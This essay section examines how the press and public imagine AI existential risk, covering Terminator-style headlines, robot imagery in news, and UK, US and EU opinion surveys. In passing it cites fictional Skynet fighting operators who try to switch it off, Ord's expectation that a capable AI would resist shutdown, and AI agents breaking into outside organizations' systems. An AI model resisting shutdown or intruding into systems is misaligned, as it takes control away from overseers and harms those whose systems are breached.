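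*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the wider claim that talk of existential risk has led politicians to concentrate on future AI, which could distract them from current harms. It finds this argument "largely unsupported", because attention to immediate concerns hasn't fallen and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of existential risk. The European Union's AI Act fits this pattern, since it contains rules on both. Distraction is still possible, though, because attention to current harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

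Some campaigners worry that warnings about extinction don't hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings haven't produced lasting public pressure. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the risk relates to their own lives. They say concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and they report testing messages on 1,063 people. Their organizations want to campaign effectively, so they have a reason to abandon messages that fail. If they are right, warnings about extinction can't have drawn much public energy away from other causes, though the warnings may still have influenced officials and funders.

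### Robots in the headlines

In 2012, Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, announced their plan for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The centre said it would look at biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence", but the public read about it under headlines such as the BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, with a picture of the robot from *The Terminator*. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) described the subject as robots taking over the world "Terminator style".

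Price, however, told the news agency AFP that the danger came from machines that were not malicious but "whose interests don't include us". In Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), he compared the danger to the way humans have threatened other animals by spreading across the planet and using up the resources those animals depend on. This is close to Moravec's argument about competition, and an armed robot is a poor illustration of it.

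The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic* collects headlines such as "'Terminator centre' to open at Cambridge University" and explains why journalists write them. An old university studying a wild threat makes a good story. Illustrators use pictures that everyone recognizes, even after researchers have said that the real danger is different. Journalists then copy one another and get their own ideas of the subject from the coverage.

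The post warns that such pictures may lead people to dismiss the subject before considering it. Under what it calls the "silliness heuristic", people reject an idea because it sounds absurd, seems to have no practical use, or would embarrass them if they took it seriously. This saves time with most nonsense but works badly for dangers outside anyone's experience. The explanation is plausible, although the post doesn't measure the effect. The centre opened despite the headlines, and by 2016 it was submitting evidence to Parliament.

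The journalist Matthew Yglesias thinks researchers should stop apologizing for comparing AI risk to the Terminator films. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, he points out that Skynet, a military computer system, causes the films' catastrophe by starting a nuclear war, and that the android with the shotgun is a later detail. In the second film, Skynet attacks because its operators panic and try to switch it off, much as Ord expects a capable AI to resist shutdown. In the third, the heroes learn that they have only delayed Skynet, which Yglesias connects to the difficulty of stopping military research while rival countries continue theirs.

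His defence works for people who remember the plot. He admits that many remember mainly Arnold Schwarzenegger, and he isn't sure that explaining AI risk to a mass audience matters much. A newspaper picture of a metal skull with red eyes shows the android but leaves out Skynet, the part of the story that he finds useful.

### How often the press uses robot pictures

Researchers object to robot pictures in ordinary AI news too. AI Myths, a project that corrects misconceptions about AI, cites an article about small businesses illustrated with R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. Maggie Mustaklem, an Oxford researcher who discusses such images in Reuters Institute's *What’s wrong with the robots?*, has compared the practice to illustrating an article about apples with a photograph of a pear. AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* argues that stock photos of humanoid robots obscure AI's nature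 as a tool without agency. That objection is now weaker than the others. It fits software that finds patterns in data, but AI agents now carry out long tasks by themselves and have broken into outside organizations' systems.

Few studies have counted how often news images of AI show robots. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025), in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, examined 818 images from 589 articles about AI in six German newspapers and magazines. The articles came from 2019 and from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People appeared more often than robots, and the images generally matched the articles. The paper also reviews an earlier study, which found people in 72 percent of the *New York Times*' AI pictures and 85 percent of *China Daily*'s. When those newspapers did show AI itself, they usually showed a humanoid robot. Another study used software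 to classify news images from 2015 to 2019 and found that robots were the most common type, but it didn't name all the outlets it covered.

These results may differ because the studies covered different publications. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues chose serious national newspapers after an initial check found few illustrated articles about AI in the tabloids. They also counted articles on every aspect of AI, and most of these articles probably had nothing to do with extinction. Their figures therefore weaken the claim that robots dominate AI news in general, but don't show how often editors illustrate stories about existential risk with a robot.

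The wording of a headline can be enough to make AI seem human. *AnthroScore* (2024) measures this by using a language model to estimate whether the words around a term such as "AI" suit a person or a thing. News headlines scored as more humanlike than the summaries of research papers, even when the comparison included only papers cited in news articles. The humanlike sentences typically used verbs such as "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool", while sentences that treated AI as a thing described people using or building it.

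### What people picture when they hear "AI"

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel, weighted to represent the UK population. They asked those who had heard of AI, "How would you describe Artificial Intelligence (AI) to a friend?" Of the 622 people who answered, 42 percent described computers doing something like thinking or learning, and 25 percent mentioned robots.

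In their summary, Cave and colleagues write that this 25 percent "thought it meant robots", which goes a little too far, because someone who says that AI controls robots isn't confusing the two. Still, they are reasonably concerned that people who picture AI with a body may worry about robots with guns and overlook biased software. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, two of whom named *The Terminator*, so the survey gives little evidence that films caused the association.

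They also asked about eight possible effects of AI, without using the word "robot" in any of them. These were the results for the three most relevant here:

| Statement | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI might make people over-reliant on machines and replace humans in jobs, relationships and socializing | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| AI might let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
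| AI might strengthen the country's military power through smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |

None of the eight statements worried people more than the first, which is closer to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe than to an uprising. Although the statement about weapons mentioned only a benefit, twice as many people were concerned as excited by it.

Americans also associated AI with machines that have bodies. In a 2018 survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked them which of ten technologies use AI (*General attitudes toward AI*, Center for the Governance of AI, 2019). Most chose social robots (64 percent), driverless cars (56 percent) and autonomous drones (54 percent), but most did not choose Google Search, Google Translate or film recommendations, which also use AI. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021), a review of surveys from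 many countries, found that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI in human terms. Both findings predate ChatGPT, which has since given hundreds of millions of people experience of AI without a body.

### Whether "robot" and "AI" get different answers

Zhang and Dafoe tested whether Americans respond differently to the words "AI" and "robots". They used a statement from a 2017 Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey: "Robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management." Each respondent saw one of three versions, about AI, robots or both. The answers to the three versions were statistically indistinguishable. Across all versions, 82 percent agreed, compared with 88 percent in the EU.

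One explanation is that people already think of robots when they read "AI", so the wording makes little difference. Another is that hardly anyone opposes careful management of a new technology. Only 6 percent of the Americans disagreed, which left little room for the wording to affect the result. A question that divides people more evenly, such as whether to ban something, would be a better test of whether the wording matters.

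People react differently to different uses of AI. In *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*, Rodriguez (2017) reports that a survey for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, found the British public more afraid of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. People can easily imagine a car hitting them, but someone wrongly marked as suspicious by a police computer may never find out. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) complains that research on public attitudes still tends to treat AI as a single thing.

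Survey questions that combine robots and AI also make trends hard to interpret. Eurobarometer found that 70 percent of Europeans had a positive view of robots in 2012 and 64 percent in 2014. The 2017 question covered "robots and artificial intelligence", and 61 percent were positive. Europeans may have become slightly less positive about robots, or some may have answered less favourably because the question now included AI.

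### How many people expect a catastrophe

In a British Science Association poll of more than 2,000 people in 2016, 36 percent thought AI posed a threat to humanity's long-term survival (Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016)). Other questions in the poll covered "robots or AI" together. Two years later, 12 percent of Americans surveyed by Zhang and Dafoe expected the effect of machines that could do most human work to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". The gap is weak evidence of a difference between the two countries, because the first question was about whether a threat existed and the second was about what people expected to happen.

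Zhang and Dafoe also asked Americans how likely 15 risks were to occur within ten years, each of which could seriously affect at least a tenth of the world's population. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives harmful consequences of AI an average likelihood of 45 percent, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest. Natural disasters ranked highest, at 69 percent. Zhang and Dafoe warn against taking these percentages literally because people tended to choose options near the middle of the scale.

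Later surveys found strong support for restrictions. The Sentience Institute, an American research organization, surveyed a total of 3,500 adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69 percent supported a ban on sentient AI. Many of the questions use the combined term "robots/AIs", so the answers don't show whether opinions of the two differ. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on superhuman AI, published a poll of 2,000 Americans. In that poll, 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Opinion was more mixed in a nationally representative survey reported by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), in which Americans saw both risks and benefits in AI, much as they had in 2022.

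An Ipsos poll published in 2021 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found that 61 percent of people across 28 countries opposed using autonomous weapons in war. About two-thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, a moral objection that would apply even to a single drone. But in an experiment published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them.
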